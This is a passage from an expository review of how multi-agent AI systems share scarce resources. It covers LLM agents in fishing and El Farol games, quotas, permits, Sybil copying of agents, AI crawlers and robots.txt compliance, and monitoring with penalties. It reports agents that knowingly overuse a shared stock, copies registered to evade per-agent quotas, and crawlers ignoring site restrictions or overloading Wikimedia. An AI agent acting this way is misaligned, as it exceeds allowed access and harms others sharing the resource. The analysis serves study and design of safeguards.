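Yadav and colleagues' method suggests a way to tell whether an agent overuses the lake because it misunderstands it or despite understanding it. In one version, each agent names a catch limit that a program then enforces on everyone, including that agent. Even a selfish agent should name 10 tons, so a wrong answer points to misunderstanding. In the other version, the program tells each agent that 10 tons is the sustainable share and lets it choose its own catch. If an agent names 10 tons in the first version but takes 20 in the second, it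 understands the lake and overuses it anyway.

A tester could then run one model at several levels of reasoning effort, with instructions to maximise either its own catch or the group's. If the two-stage account is right, telling agents the sustainable share should help most at low effort, and changing the goal should matter most at high effort. The account would be wrong if agents that had misunderstood the lake kept overfishing after they could correctly state the limit, or if agents that understood it caught the same amount under either goal. It would also be doubtful if more reasoning led agents with the group goal to catch more than the lake could replace. None of the studies above varies effort and goal together on a resource that can run out.

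## Varying scarcity and the number of agents

Whether greater skill helps or harms a group can depend on how plentiful the resource is and how many agents share it. Suppose five agents always take as much as they can from the 100-ton lake, and each can catch 9 tons a month. Together they take 45 tons a month, which the lake can replace, so they catch 540 tons in a year. If greater skill lets each catch 12 tons a month, they empty the lake in the third month, after catching 160 tons in total. In a lake twice the size, the same increase in skill would raise the year's catch from 540 tons to 720. Four of the more skilled agents could also fish the original lake without depleting it, because they would take only 48 tons a month.

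The result here depends on how much of the resource there is for each agent, so a comparison of weak and strong agents can reverse when scarcity changes. Scarcity also changed behaviour in earlier experiments. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' models overused their energy reserve only when it refilled too slowly, and Leibo and colleagues' agents fought more when apples were scarce.

### A crossover at half as many places as agents

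In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) varies scarcity by giving a shared resource between one and six places, such as charging points for electric cars. Seven agents repeatedly decide whether to try to use it. If more agents try than there are places, the resource overloads. An agent scores +1 if it tries when there is room or holds back when there is an overload, and −1 otherwise. This is a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which people want to go to a bar only if it won't be crowded.

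The agents use six small language models, one of them twice, with 124 to 410 million adjustable values each. A round works as follows:

1. The model reads how many agents tried in recent rounds, for example "3,1,2,4,", and gives a probability for each possible next number.
2. A program that knows the capacity adds up the probabilities of all the numbers that would fit. The sum, *f*, is the agent's forecast that there will be room.
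3. The agent tries with probability *df* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *f*), where *d* is its disposition. At *d* = 1 it follows the forecast, and at *d* = 0 it does the opposite.

Johnson compares five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Agents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Identical, with no learning |
| 2 | Identical, but their dispositions adapt to rewards |
| 3 | Different models that always follow their forecasts |
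| 4 | Different models whose dispositions adapt |
| 5 | As level 4, but agents also form "tribes" with others of similar disposition |

Johnson calculated the results for levels 1 and 2 and simulated the other three, with 20 runs of 500 rounds at each capacity. When there were places for fewer than about half the agents, level 1 overloaded the resource least often and level 2 most often. With more places than that, levels 4 and 5 did best, and when places were plentiful they almost never caused an overload. The ranking changed at about the same ratio of places to agents in groups of 11 and 15.

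Tribes lowered the overload rate under scarcity and raised it otherwise. In groups of 15, the rate fell by 12 percentage points when there were six places and rose by 9 when there were ten. Johnson concludes that a city with seven electric cars should give them identical, cheap software if it has two charging stations, but should invest in diverse models that learn if it has five.

### Why choices that move together cause overload

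Suppose four agents share two places and each tries half the time. Average demand then equals capacity, but the overload rate depends on how the agents' choices are related:

| How the agents choose | Possible demand | Variance of demand | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 to 4 | 1 | 31% |
| All four alike | 0 or 4 | 4 | 50% |
| In two pairs, independent of each other | 0, 2 or 4 | 2 | 25% |
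| In two pairs that always do the opposite of each other | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give the general formula. If *N* agents each try with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' choices, then

variance of demand = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

Even a weak correlation matters in a large group, because it is multiplied by *N* − 1. With 101 agents, a correlation of 0.01 doubles the variance. Language models may well make correlated choices, since they learn from similar text and here read the same history. For example, if every agent predicts a third quiet round after two, they all try at once.

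Higher variance can still come with fewer overloads. Two independent pairs produce twice the variance of four independent agents but fewer overloads, because one pair exactly fits the two places. Johnson explains the effect of tribes in a similar way. The seven agents usually split into two opposing tribes of three, plus one loner, and the effect depends on whether the tribes fit into the available places.

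When average demand is above capacity, agents can cause fewer overloads by all making the same choice than by choosing independently. If the four agents had only one place, they would overload it in 69% of rounds when choosing independently and in 50% when all choosing the same.

### Did the experiment vary intelligence?

Johnson's five levels differ in diversity and adaptation, not in the strength of the models, although the title attributes the worse outcomes to increasing intelligence. Level 1 does not need a language model. Its agents try for a place with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents, so their average demand always matches capacity.

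The other agents never see the capacity. The program uses it to compute their forecasts, but nothing makes their average demand match it. At levels 4 and 5, the dispositions start evenly spread between 0 and 1. If all the models made the same forecast, the agents would at first try half the time on average, whatever the forecast was. Johnson reports that demand at level 5 stays around three or four agents even when capacity is higher.

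This difference alone can produce the crossover. The table gives the calculated overload rates for seven agents that choose independently, either with level 1's probability or by flipping a fair coin:

| Places | Probability matched to capacity | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Which method is better changes between three and four places, about half the number of agents. Coin-flippers reproduce the main pattern without a model, diversity or learning. Their 94% with one place is close to the 91.5% that Johnson found at level 5. The experiment therefore mainly shows the value of matching demand to capacity when places are scarce.

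The coins also suggest a simpler explanation for the effect of tribes. If tribes make demand swing more widely around an average of 3.5, it will drop to two or below more often, which helps when there are two places. It will also rise above five more often, which hurts when there are five.

Counting only overloads favours agents that ask for too little. With six places, the coin-flippers almost never cause an overload, but they leave about 2.5 places empty on average.

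The scoring also affects how to interpret Johnson's finding that some agents profit while the system fails. When the resource had only one place, level 5 agents that tended to follow their forecasts won 84% of the time. But the resource overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, and in those rounds only agents that stayed away could win. So at least about nine-tenths of these agents' wins must have come from staying away.

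Overload also differs from overuse, because an overcrowded charging station has just as many places the next hour. In the lake, unlike in Johnson's game, swings in demand can run down the stock even if the average catch is sustainable, because a month of light fishing adds no fish to a lake that is already full.

### Larger commercial models

Mori and Johnson put commercial models in a similar game, in groups of three or four with one or two places available. They told the agents the group size and the number of places. In groups of four with two places, larger models (GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, and smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8%. Agents that chose at random with a probability matched to capacity would overload it in 31.25% of rounds.

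The random agents are a demanding standard, because the language models' instructions were to maximise their own score, not to prevent overloads. If four selfish agents all try with the same probability, trying and not trying score equally well on average when that probability is about 65%. At that probability, they overload the two places in 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close to this selfish benchmark, and only the larger ones were clearly worse.

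The comparison of model sizes is weak evidence about capability. The 43 runs also differed in group size, capacity, personality prompts and the method of adding randomness, and Mori and Johnson acknowledge that these differences may have affected the result. They report no significance tests for it. Personality prompts made a much bigger difference than size. In groups of three larger models with one place, the overload rates were:

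| Personality given to all three agents | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Trend-follower | 81% |
| Optimist | 89% |

If the runs with larger models included more optimists, that alone could explain why those models did worse. Johnson nevertheless cites this comparison as evidence that larger models coordinate less well.

Asking too often is enough to explain why the optimists overloaded the resource. Three independent agents that each asked 80% of the time would overload a single place in 90% of rounds. Moving together was not the main cause, since the correlations between agents' choices in these groups were low. Telling agents to randomise would not fix the overload unless they also asked less often.

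Overly cautious agents waited a long time for a place. When Mori and Johnson sorted the agents from all 43 runs by behaviour, about a quarter fell into a group that tried for a place in only 20% of rounds. These agents' longest waits averaged more than 73 rounds. A tester should therefore record each agent's longest wait as well as the overload rate.

### Halving the supply of jobs

*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) studied scarcity among five agents that need energy to keep running. The agents use energy for every word or part of a word they generate, and larger models use more for each. They earn energy by answering exam questions, called jobs, and agents that solve the same job split the reward. An agent that runs out of energy stops until another donates some. The researchers told the agents to maximise either their own energy or the group's, and supplied either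 12 new jobs per round or only 6. They ran each version five times, for up to 30 rounds.

| Model | Rounds active when competing, 12 jobs and 6 jobs | Energy earned per unit spent when cooperating, 12 jobs and 6 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30, 30 | 0.71, 0.67 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 30, 30 | 0.91, 1.27 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30, 30 | 0.86, 1.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0, 9.2 | 0.45, 0.29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.2, 7.2 | 0.36, 0.33 |

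Scarcity did not cause a general collapse. When cooperating, two of the smaller models even earned more per unit of energy under scarcity. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a shorter list of jobs took less energy to think about, which partly made up for the lost opportunities. These two models also attempted more hard jobs and solved more of them. The gains may be partly due to chance, since each condition had only five runs and results differed widely between runs.

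Six jobs were also still enough for each of the five agents to have its own, though agents chose the same job more often than before. To test how agents behave when there are too few jobs for everyone, a tester would have to offer four or fewer.

The larger models' poor results do not show that capability is harmful under scarcity. When Hansen and colleagues removed the extra energy charge for larger models, with 12 jobs per round, no agent ran out of energy. The larger models still used the most energy, but they earned more than they used. The researchers did not repeat this test with 6 jobs per round. New jobs also arrive every round whatever the agents do, so the agents can't deplete a stock.

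### From groups of 4 to groups of 64

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* does use a stock in the two-choice game described earlier. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) write strategies for users who want their agent to act either selfishly or for the collective good. Each model describes a strategy in words and then turns it into a program that decides in each round whether to hold back. Because the programs play without calling the model again, the researchers could test groups of 4 to 256 agents and inspect the strategies in advance.

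The researchers then simulated users who copy success:

1. Each user has a model and an attitude, selfish or collective, and draws a matching strategy.
2. The strategies play in groups.
3. Each user looks at one other user at random and copies that user's model and attitude with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*β*Δ)). Here Δ is how much better the other user did, and *β* sets how strongly success matters.
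4. Now and then, a user's model or attitude changes at random.

After 2,000 rounds of copying, groups of 4 agents achieved 91% of the attainable range of welfare, where 0% is the lowest possible total payoff and 100% is the highest. Groups of 64 achieved 15%. The initial stock was proportional to the number of agents, so larger groups started with the same amount per agent as smaller ones.

The proposed explanation is group selection. Collective users tend to do worse than selfish ones in the same group, but a group of only collective users can do much better than other groups, so people copy its members. If half the users are collective and groups form at random, one in 16 groups of four will be entirely collective on average. For a group of 64, the chance is about 1 in 18 quintillion. The incentive to hold back is also weaker in a larger group, as it is in the lake.

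Group selection is not the whole explanation, as the results for different values of *β* show:

| *β* | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 83% | 61% | 24% | 36% |
| 1 | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |
| 4 | 94% | 12% | 8% | 6% |

At the highest value, small groups did best although few users chose collective strategies. Most users (87%) had chosen Gemini's selfish strategies, which preserve the stock fairly well in groups of 4. Gemini did not keep this advantage in larger groups, so testing only groups of 4 would have led to choosing the wrong model. In groups of 64, even Gemini's collective strategies reached only about half of the attainable welfare when everyone used them.

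The simulation assumes that users can see how well others did and care only about payoff, so it excludes loyalty and switching costs. The agents are anonymous, cannot talk and cannot revise their strategies during a game, which leaves out reputation and discussion, either of which might help large groups. The figures are therefore more reliable as evidence that larger groups are at greater risk than as a forecast of how much welfare real users would lose.

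An earlier version of the study tested other models. When most users wanted exploitative strategies, the weaker Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B preserved more welfare than newer models that reason before answering. But these two wrote almost the same strategies whichever attitude the user asked for. Their agents may have held back because the models followed the instruction poorly, so the result may not mean that weaker models are safer.

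In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint et al. (2026) found that the effects of interaction between language models change nonlinearly with the number of agents. They used a coordination task with no resource to deplete, but the result is another reason not to extrapolate from a group of five to a group of a hundred. A tester can separate crowding from scarcity by running several group sizes twice, once with a resource that grows in proportion to the group and once with a resource of fixed size.

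## Setting who may take from the resource, and how much

A boundary rule can prevent overuse by limiting how much the whole group takes, or by making users bear the losses they cause, for example by giving each of them a separate part of the resource.

Suppose a rule-maker divides the 100-ton lake into five ponds that each hold up to 20 tons, and gives one to each agent. Each agent is then the only user of its pond, and for every ton it leaves in the water it gets back two tons, instead of 0.4 as in the shared lake. Holding back is therefore worthwhile if its discount factor *γ* is above 1/2.

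This works only if the fish mostly stay where they are. Suppose a fraction *m* of the fish spreads evenly over all five ponds each month. An owner then keeps 1 − 0.8*m* of what its fish become, so leaving a ton is worthwhile when

2*γ*(1 − 0.8*m*) > 1

With *γ* at 0.9, the ponds still protect the fish as long as no more than about 55% of the fish mix between ponds. Above that, each owner does better by emptying its own pond.

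A limit on the total catch, such as 50 tons a month for the whole group, protects the lake however much the fish move. But each agent would still like more than its share, so someone has to enforce the limit. If the limit isn't divided into shares, agents also race to take what they can before the others do. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a team of agents that share a fixed daily credit for an online service. No agent gains by saving credit, so the team uses it up long before the reset and every task stalls, including those of agents that used little.

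### Territories that users defend themselves

Users sometimes create territories without a rule-maker. Perolat and colleagues cite studies of fisheries where this happened, including lobster fisheries in Maine and in Northumberland, England. They also cite *Turfs in the Lab*, a 2008 laboratory experiment by Marco Janssen and Elinor Ostrom. In experiments of this type, people move a figure around a screen to collect a resource that regrows, and earn money in proportion to what they collect. Janssen and Ostrom's participants often cooperated by dividing the area into territories.

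Perolat and colleagues tested whether learning agents would also do this by changing the commons harvest game so that only one of the twelve agents could fire the beam. That agent learned to stay in a small part of the map and remove any other agent that entered. It generally kept the apples in its territory growing, while the other eleven stripped most of the rest of the map. It also collected more apples than they did, although it covered less ground and spent time firing.

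This agent could conserve apples without being told to, because the apples it left were still there when it returned. However, the experiment doesn't fully separate the effects of ownership and crowding, because one agent used the guarded area while eleven shared the rest. A useful control would put one agent without a beam in a walled-off area of the same size. If that agent also preserved its apples, exclusion would be enough, and the beam would matter only as a way to achieve it.

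Perolat and colleagues then gave the beam to all twelve agents and changed the map. They compared four maps:

| Map | Result |
|---|---|
| Four walled regions with one entrance each | Unequal rewards, but the agent that was ahead early in training later lost its lead |
| The same, but apples grow closer together in one region and so regrow faster | Unequal rewards, and the early leader stayed ahead |
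| Four walled regions with three entrances each | No lasting advantage for the early leader |
| No walls | No lasting advantage for the early leader |

Rewards were more unequal where a region was easier to guard. On maps with single entrances, the first agent to learn to keep others out took most of the apples for a long time. When one region was better than the rest, the other agents never caught up.

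This inequality came from how the agents got their territories, not from the boundaries alone. There were four regions for twelve agents, and the first agent to learn to fight could claim the best one. A rule-maker could avoid much of this inequality by assigning equal areas in advance. But if agents have to win their territories, a tester should measure equality as well as the resource stock.

### What the rule-maker has to know

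If the rule-maker can't divide the resource itself, it can divide the right to take from it. An individual quota limits how much each user may take in a period. A tradable permit also allows its holder to take a certain amount, but the holder can sell it to another user. These rules require different information:

| Rule | What the rule-maker must know | What it can leave to the users |
|---|---|---|
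| Territories | Whether the resource stays within the boundaries, and who crosses them | Working out the sustainable yield |
| Individual quotas | The sustainable yield, each user's catch and, to avoid waste, each user's needs | Little beyond how to use their quotas |
| Tradable permits | The sustainable yield, each user's catch and who holds each permit | Working out who needs the resource most |

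Territories remove the conflict between agents and require the least knowledge from the rule-maker about how the resource regrows, but they depend on the users being competent. An agent that misunderstands regrowth will ruin its own territory even if nobody else can enter, although the damage stops there. A quota would be safer for language models that emptied GovSim's lake because they misjudged the limit, since the rule-maker does the calculation for them.

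That calculation has to be kept up to date. Ten tons each is safe while the lake is full. Suppose a disease kills 20 of the 100 tons, and the agents go on taking 50 a month. The remaining 30 tons double to 60. The next month's catch leaves 10, which double to 20, and in the third month the agents empty the lake without exceeding their quotas. A better rule is to leave at least 50 tons in the water each month. The agents would take only 30 tons after the disease, and the lake would be full again a month later. But someone has to measure the stock every month to apply this rule.

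Permits help when users' needs differ. Suppose two of the five agents need 16 tons a month and the other three need 6. Together they need 50 tons, but with equal quotas of 10, the first two are each 6 tons short while the others have 12 tons to spare. The rule-maker could adjust the quotas, but every agent would have a reason to exaggerate its needs. With permits, the three agents can sell what they don't need to the other two, and the total stays at 50.

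Permits for this lake should expire every month. If the agents saved half of them in the first month, they would catch 25 tons, and the lake would refill only to 100 tons, the most it can hold. The next month they could use the saved permits along with the new ones to take 75 tons, leaving 25 that grow to 50. A normal catch of 50 tons the month after would then empty the lake. Trading also lets a rich agent buy most of the permits, which doesn't threaten the stock but can leave the others with nothing.

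A rule-maker can also charge for use. In this lake, a constant fee per ton would not make agents wait, because they would have to pay it on next month's fish too. Taking a ton now would still be more attractive than getting 0.4 tons later, unless the fee was high enough to stop fishing altogether. To make agents wait, the fee per ton would have to rise with the catch. For example, charging more than the fish are worth for every ton above 10 would work in practice like a 10-ton quota enforced by a fine.

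### An allocation rule learned for people

Rules that respond to the state of the resource are hard to design by hand, so *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to find one. In this study, the learning agent set the rule and people used the resource.

Groups of four played an online game with a pool that began at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, a manager handed out units from the pool, and each player decided how many to keep and how many to return. Players earned money for the units they kept. The returned units grew by 40% and went back into the pool. If the manager handed out all 200 units, players had to return about 143, or five-sevenths, to refill the pool. Players didn't know the game would last 40 rounds.

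Koster and colleagues first tested rules of the form

share for player *i* = *w* × (*R*/4) + (1 − *w*) × *R* × (*cᵢ*/*C*)

where *R* is the size of the pool, *cᵢ* is what player *i* returned in the last round and *C* is what all four returned. With *w* at 1, everyone gets the same, so a player who returns nothing loses no more than the others. With *w* at 0, players get shares in proportion to what they returned. A player who returns nothing even once then gets nothing in the next round, so has nothing to return, and is out for good.

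To train the learning manager, the researchers recorded several hundred games and built neural networks that imitated the players. The manager practised on these virtual players and got a reward for the total that they kept over the whole game. The researchers then tested it on new people, with 40 groups for each rule:

| Rule | Games in which the pool lasted 40 rounds | All four players still taking part in those games | Inequality (Gini coefficient) |
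|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (*w* = 1) | 5% | All of them | About 0.1 |
| Mixed (*w* = 0.5) | 30% | All of them | About 0.1 |
| Proportional shares (*w* = 0) | 60% | None of them | Just under 0.4 |
| Learned rule | 65% | More than half | Just over 0.2 |

The Gini coefficient is 1 minus the equality measure described earlier, so 0 means everyone earned the same. It was low under equal shares mainly because the pool usually collapsed and everyone earned little. Under the learned rule, players kept about 150% more than under proportional shares, the best of the other three rules.

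The learned manager shared more equally when the pool was large and favoured reliable players when it was small. When players returned too little, it cut them off, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. Unlike the proportional rule, it gave them the means to start contributing again.

The manager's neural network was hard to interpret, so Koster and colleagues wrote a simple rule that behaved similarly. It uses the formula above, but lets *w* depend on the pool:

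*w* = (*R*/200)²²

When the pool holds 200 units, the whole allocation is split equally. At 190 units, only about a third is split equally, and at 180 about a tenth. Below that, nearly all of the allocation depends on what players returned. Suppose one player keeps all 50 units in the first round while the other three return five-sevenths of theirs. The pool falls to 150, and that player's next share is less than a tenth of a unit. To bring that player back, the others have to return more than five-sevenths until the pool is almost full.

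In a second experiment, the simple rule did about as well as the learned manager and produced less inequality. The researchers then retrained the manager on data from 453 more groups. The new version let players keep more than the simple rule did, but distributed it less equally. Players preferred the simple rule and found it fairer and easier to understand. This comparison slightly favours the simple rule, because the instructions explained how it worked but gave only the goal of the learned manager.

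When groups played three games in a row, the total that players kept rose from the first game to the third under the new version but fell under proportional shares. This suggests that people did not learn to exploit the new version, at least within three games.

All the players lived in the UK or the US. The manager set how much each of them received from the pool, so the result applies more to resources whose owner can physically control the supply, such as computing time, than to an open fishing ground. Artificial agents might respond differently from people to being cut off and readmitted. A designer who wanted such a rule for them could train the manager directly on the agents it would supply, without first building imitations of them.

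### When one user can become many

The simple rule gives each player an equal share when the pool is full. This is reasonable when each player is a different person, but an operator can copy an artificial agent at almost no cost.

Suppose five operators each have one agent at the lake, with a quota of 10 tons per agent. One operator registers four more copies of its agent, which makes nine agents in total. They take 90 tons in the first month, and the remaining 10 grow to 20. In the second month they empty the lake without any agent exceeding its quota.

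The rule-maker could instead divide 50 tons by the number of agents. The lake would survive, but the operator with five agents would get about 28 tons and each of the others about 5.6. The other operators would then have a reason to make copies too. If all five operators ran the same number of agents, each operator would get 10 tons again, but the rule-maker would have many more agents to check.

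A quota of 10 tons per operator removes the gain from copying, but only if the rule-maker can tell which agents belong to whom. There are several ways to establish this:

- **A verified operator.** Someone checks a person's or company's identity and links all its agents to it. This is the most direct solution, but the checks take work and users lose some privacy.
- **A cryptographic key.** An agent signs its requests with a secret key, so others can recognise it next time. This prevents impersonation but not copying, because anyone can generate a thousand keys. It limits copies only if an issuer gives each operator just one.
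- **A deposit.** Each agent's operator pays a sum that it loses if someone discovers that the agent is an illicit copy. If a copy brings in 10 extra tons before anyone checks, and checks catch a quarter of copies, the deposit must be worth more than 40 tons to make copying unprofitable.

Computer scientists call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues recommend linking each agent to a responsible person or organisation, so that others can see when the same one is behind several agents. They cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents per person. Having many agents isn't necessarily abuse, but on such a network a quota per agent would hardly limit anyone.

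How feasible it is to set these limits depends on who runs the agents. A company can easily keep track of its own agents. Organisations that share a resource can agree on a common register of agents and have the shared system enforce the limits. Reid and colleagues argue that they should, because an organisation that merely tells its agents to hold back will lose out to those whose agents take more. On the open internet, nobody has the authority to issue identities to all agents, and an agent that loses access can return under a new name.

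Operators gain less from copying their agents when the rules don't count users. Ten agents in one pond share the same fish that one agent would have. If the rule-maker sells permits or charges for every ton, an operator also pays the same for a given catch however many agents it uses. Giving every newcomer a free permit would reward copying again.

### AI crawlers on the open web

Websites already face this problem. Crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, collect text to train AI models or to answer users' questions. They share a website's capacity to answer requests, which recovers once demand drops, as a crowded charging station's does. The case therefore tests whether limits on access work, but not whether they prevent depletion. The incentives are still similar to those for a resource that can be depleted, because the crawler's operator gets the data while the extra load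 falls on the website and its other visitors.

Crawlers competing for training data have knocked small code-hosting sites offline, according to *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia, said that OpenAI's agents had sent its servers millions of automated requests. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the service that searches Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). Wikimedia said this may have contributed to an outage in May, when half of outside queries timed out and six servers gave out data more than 20 hours old. Its staff had to work out for themselves who was responsible.

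The usual boundary rule on the web is robots.txt, a file that states which pages a site's owner allows each crawler to fetch. Many owners also use it to request a minimum wait between visits. The file cannot block a crawler that ignores it.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, measured how well crawlers comply. On one busy university website, they replaced the usual file with three stricter versions, for two weeks each. The first requested a 30-second wait between pages, the second allowed most bots into only one section, and the third shut most bots out completely. The table gives the share of each type's behaviour that complied:

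| Type of bot | 30-second wait | One section only | Complete ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Search engine crawlers | 78% | 37% | 19% |
| Browsers run by programs, without a visible window | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| All bots | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots comply less as the rules get stricter. This is true overall, but AI assistants and data scrapers obeyed the complete ban more than the rule limiting them to one section. Among individual crawlers, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and OpenAI's GPTBot fully obeyed the ban, while ByteDance's Bytespider and Apple's Applebot almost entirely ignored it, although Apple promises to respect robots.txt. Some of these visits may have come from impostors, since a bot can identify itself by any name.

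The figures for the 30-second wait probably overstate compliance. Many bots already waited that long between visits before anyone asked them to. The researchers also measured the gaps separately for each internet address and counted an address with only one visit as compliant. A bot that used a new address for every page would have scored 100%, however quickly it requested the pages. Known bots used more than 11,000 addresses in the study's data.

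A website that limits the request rate of each address has the same weakness. A crawler with 30 addresses can wait 30 seconds between requests from each and still fetch a page every second. Kim and colleagues note that blocking addresses has limited effect because bots can easily switch to others.

Earlier evidence suggested better compliance. In a small study that Kim and colleagues cite, all six AI crawlers that had promised to respect robots.txt did so. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found moderate compliance and another in which major AI crawlers generally complied. These findings are compatible if the best-known companies mostly keep their promises while many other bots make none. Promises can also have exceptions. *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026) reports that the bot that fetches pages for ChatGPT was reaching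 sites that had disallowed it, and that OpenAI explains in its documentation why the file may not stop it.

More sites now state restrictions than enforce them. In September 2026, Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* found that nearly 40% of the world's top sites were closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt. The same month, Rijo's *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* reported a DataDome test in which 65.3% of 21,491 sites let in all ten test bots. Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject, since Zyte sells tools for collecting web data and DataDome sells protection against bots. The two samples also differ, so the figures are not directly comparable.

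AI crawler traffic has kept growing despite restrictions. Visits from AI crawlers rose by more than 60% in a year, and AI bots now make up 13% of web traffic, according to 51Degrees data reported in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026). Traffic might have grown even faster without the restrictions, but we can't tell from these figures how much faster.

*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites a comparison of news sites in which reputable sites restricted AI crawlers far more often than sites that spread misinformation. Crawlers that obey these restrictions therefore lose access to more of the reliable material, which gives their operators a reason to stop obeying. The web infrastructure company Cloudflare has introduced a robots.txt line that lets sites state separate preferences for the use of their content in search, AI answers and AI training, but crawlers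 can still ignore those preferences.

Charging for access has an advantage over limits per crawler, because a hundred copies that each fetch one page are charged as much as one crawler that fetches a hundred. None of these studies measured how much such charges reduce the load in practice. They can work only if the server refuses unpaid requests. One variant that Kim and colleagues mention, proof of work, makes the visitor's computer solve a small puzzle before it gets a page. The server doesn't need to know who is asking, so false names don't help. But human visitors' computers have to solve the puzzles too, and a company with enough computing power may be willing to keep solving them.

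## Monitoring use

Limits on access work only if someone can tell when an agent breaks them. Wikimedia, for example, could not immediately tell whose agents were putting load on its servers. A monitor may observe how much of the resource is left, the total use or each agent's use, and each allows a different response.

### What a monitor can observe

Suppose the 100-ton lake is full, and a month later it holds only 80 tons. If nothing but fishing affects the lake, the monitor can infer that the agents took 60 tons and left 40, which doubled. But the lake would also hold 80 tons if the agents took a permitted 50, the remaining 50 doubled, and a disease then killed 20. Measuring the stock is enough to set the next safe catch, but it doesn't show whether anyone broke a rule.

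By weighing the whole catch as it comes ashore, the group can tell overfishing from disease. The total is also all it needs to carry out the threat described earlier, in which everyone takes all they can once anyone takes too much. But a total of 60 tons could mean that all five agents took 12, or that four took 10 and one took 20. In the second case, cutting everyone's quota would make the four honest agents lose as much as the cheat.

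To penalise only the cheat, the monitor has to know what each agent took, and also which agents are copies with the same operator.

A well-chosen rule can make monitoring easier. *The effect of constrained communication and limited information* describes Alpine commons where users cut an agreed number of trees on a set date, then divide the wood into roughly equal stacks and assign them by lot. Nobody has to measure what each household cuts, because anyone cutting on another day is breaking the rule. A system shared by artificial agents could likewise accept requests only at set times.

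### When overuse stops paying

Suppose an agent gains *g* by overusing the resource, the monitor catches it with probability *p*, and the penalty is *F*. On average, overuse brings the agent *g* − *pF*, so it does not pay when

*pF* > *g*

For example, an agent that takes 15 tons instead of 10 gains 5. If the monitor inspects one harvest in four, the penalty must exceed 20 tons to deter this. If the monitor also confiscates the 5 extra tons, the additional fine only has to exceed 15.

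An agent can't lose more than it has, which limits how rarely a monitor can inspect. Under the formula, a monitor that inspects one harvest in a hundred has to set a penalty of more than 500 tons. If the most that the group can take from an agent is that month's catch of 15 tons, the monitor has to inspect more than a third of harvests. Rare penalties are also hard to learn from. With one inspection in a hundred, a reinforcement learner that overfishes 100 times has a 37% chance of never being penalized, and until it is, it learns that overfishing brings higher rewards.

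Monitors also make mistakes. If an honest agent gets the penalty with probability *q*, honesty costs it *qF* on average, and the condition becomes

(*p* − *q*)*F* > *g*

If the monitor wrongly penalises one honest harvest in twenty, the penalty in the example has to exceed 25 tons instead of 20.

This version also shows the weakness of observing only the total. Suppose every agent receives a fixed penalty whenever the group takes more than 50 tons. As long as the other four obey, an agent that takes 5 tons too many raises its own chance of being penalized from 0 to 1, so any penalty above 5 tons deters it. But once another agent has pushed the total over 50, everyone is penalized whatever they do. Then *p* equals *q*, and no fixed penalty is large enough to deter the others. Group penalties can therefore help keep a group obedient, but they can't restore obedience if one agent cheats regardless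 of the penalty.

### Monitoring by villagers

When one user spends a day guarding the forest, only that user loses the time, but everyone shares the benefit. Users can therefore free-ride on monitoring too, and some have to be willing to do more than self-interest requires.

*Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management* (Rustagi, 2010) looked for conditional cooperators, people who contribute more when others do, in 49 groups of forest users in Ethiopia. The study identified them with an experiment, measured how much monitoring people did with a survey, and compared both with the state of each group's forest. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, and monitoring was one of the main ways these people enforced cooperation. *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management* adds that groups had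 the best forests when they had both formal rules and cooperative values, and that neither was enough alone.

These groups had not received their monitors or their values at random, so something else may explain part of the difference. Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021), in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, avoided this problem with randomised trials in six countries. They introduced monitoring in 400 communities and compared them with 347 others:

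| Country | Resource | Main threat | Communities with the programme | Communities without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 80 | 40 |
| China | Surface water | Pollution by individuals and industry | 80 | 80 |
| Costa Rica | Groundwater | Drought, overuse | 81 | 80 |
| Liberia | Forest | Overcutting by residents | 60 | 60 |
| Peru | Forest | Extraction by outsiders | 39 | 37 |
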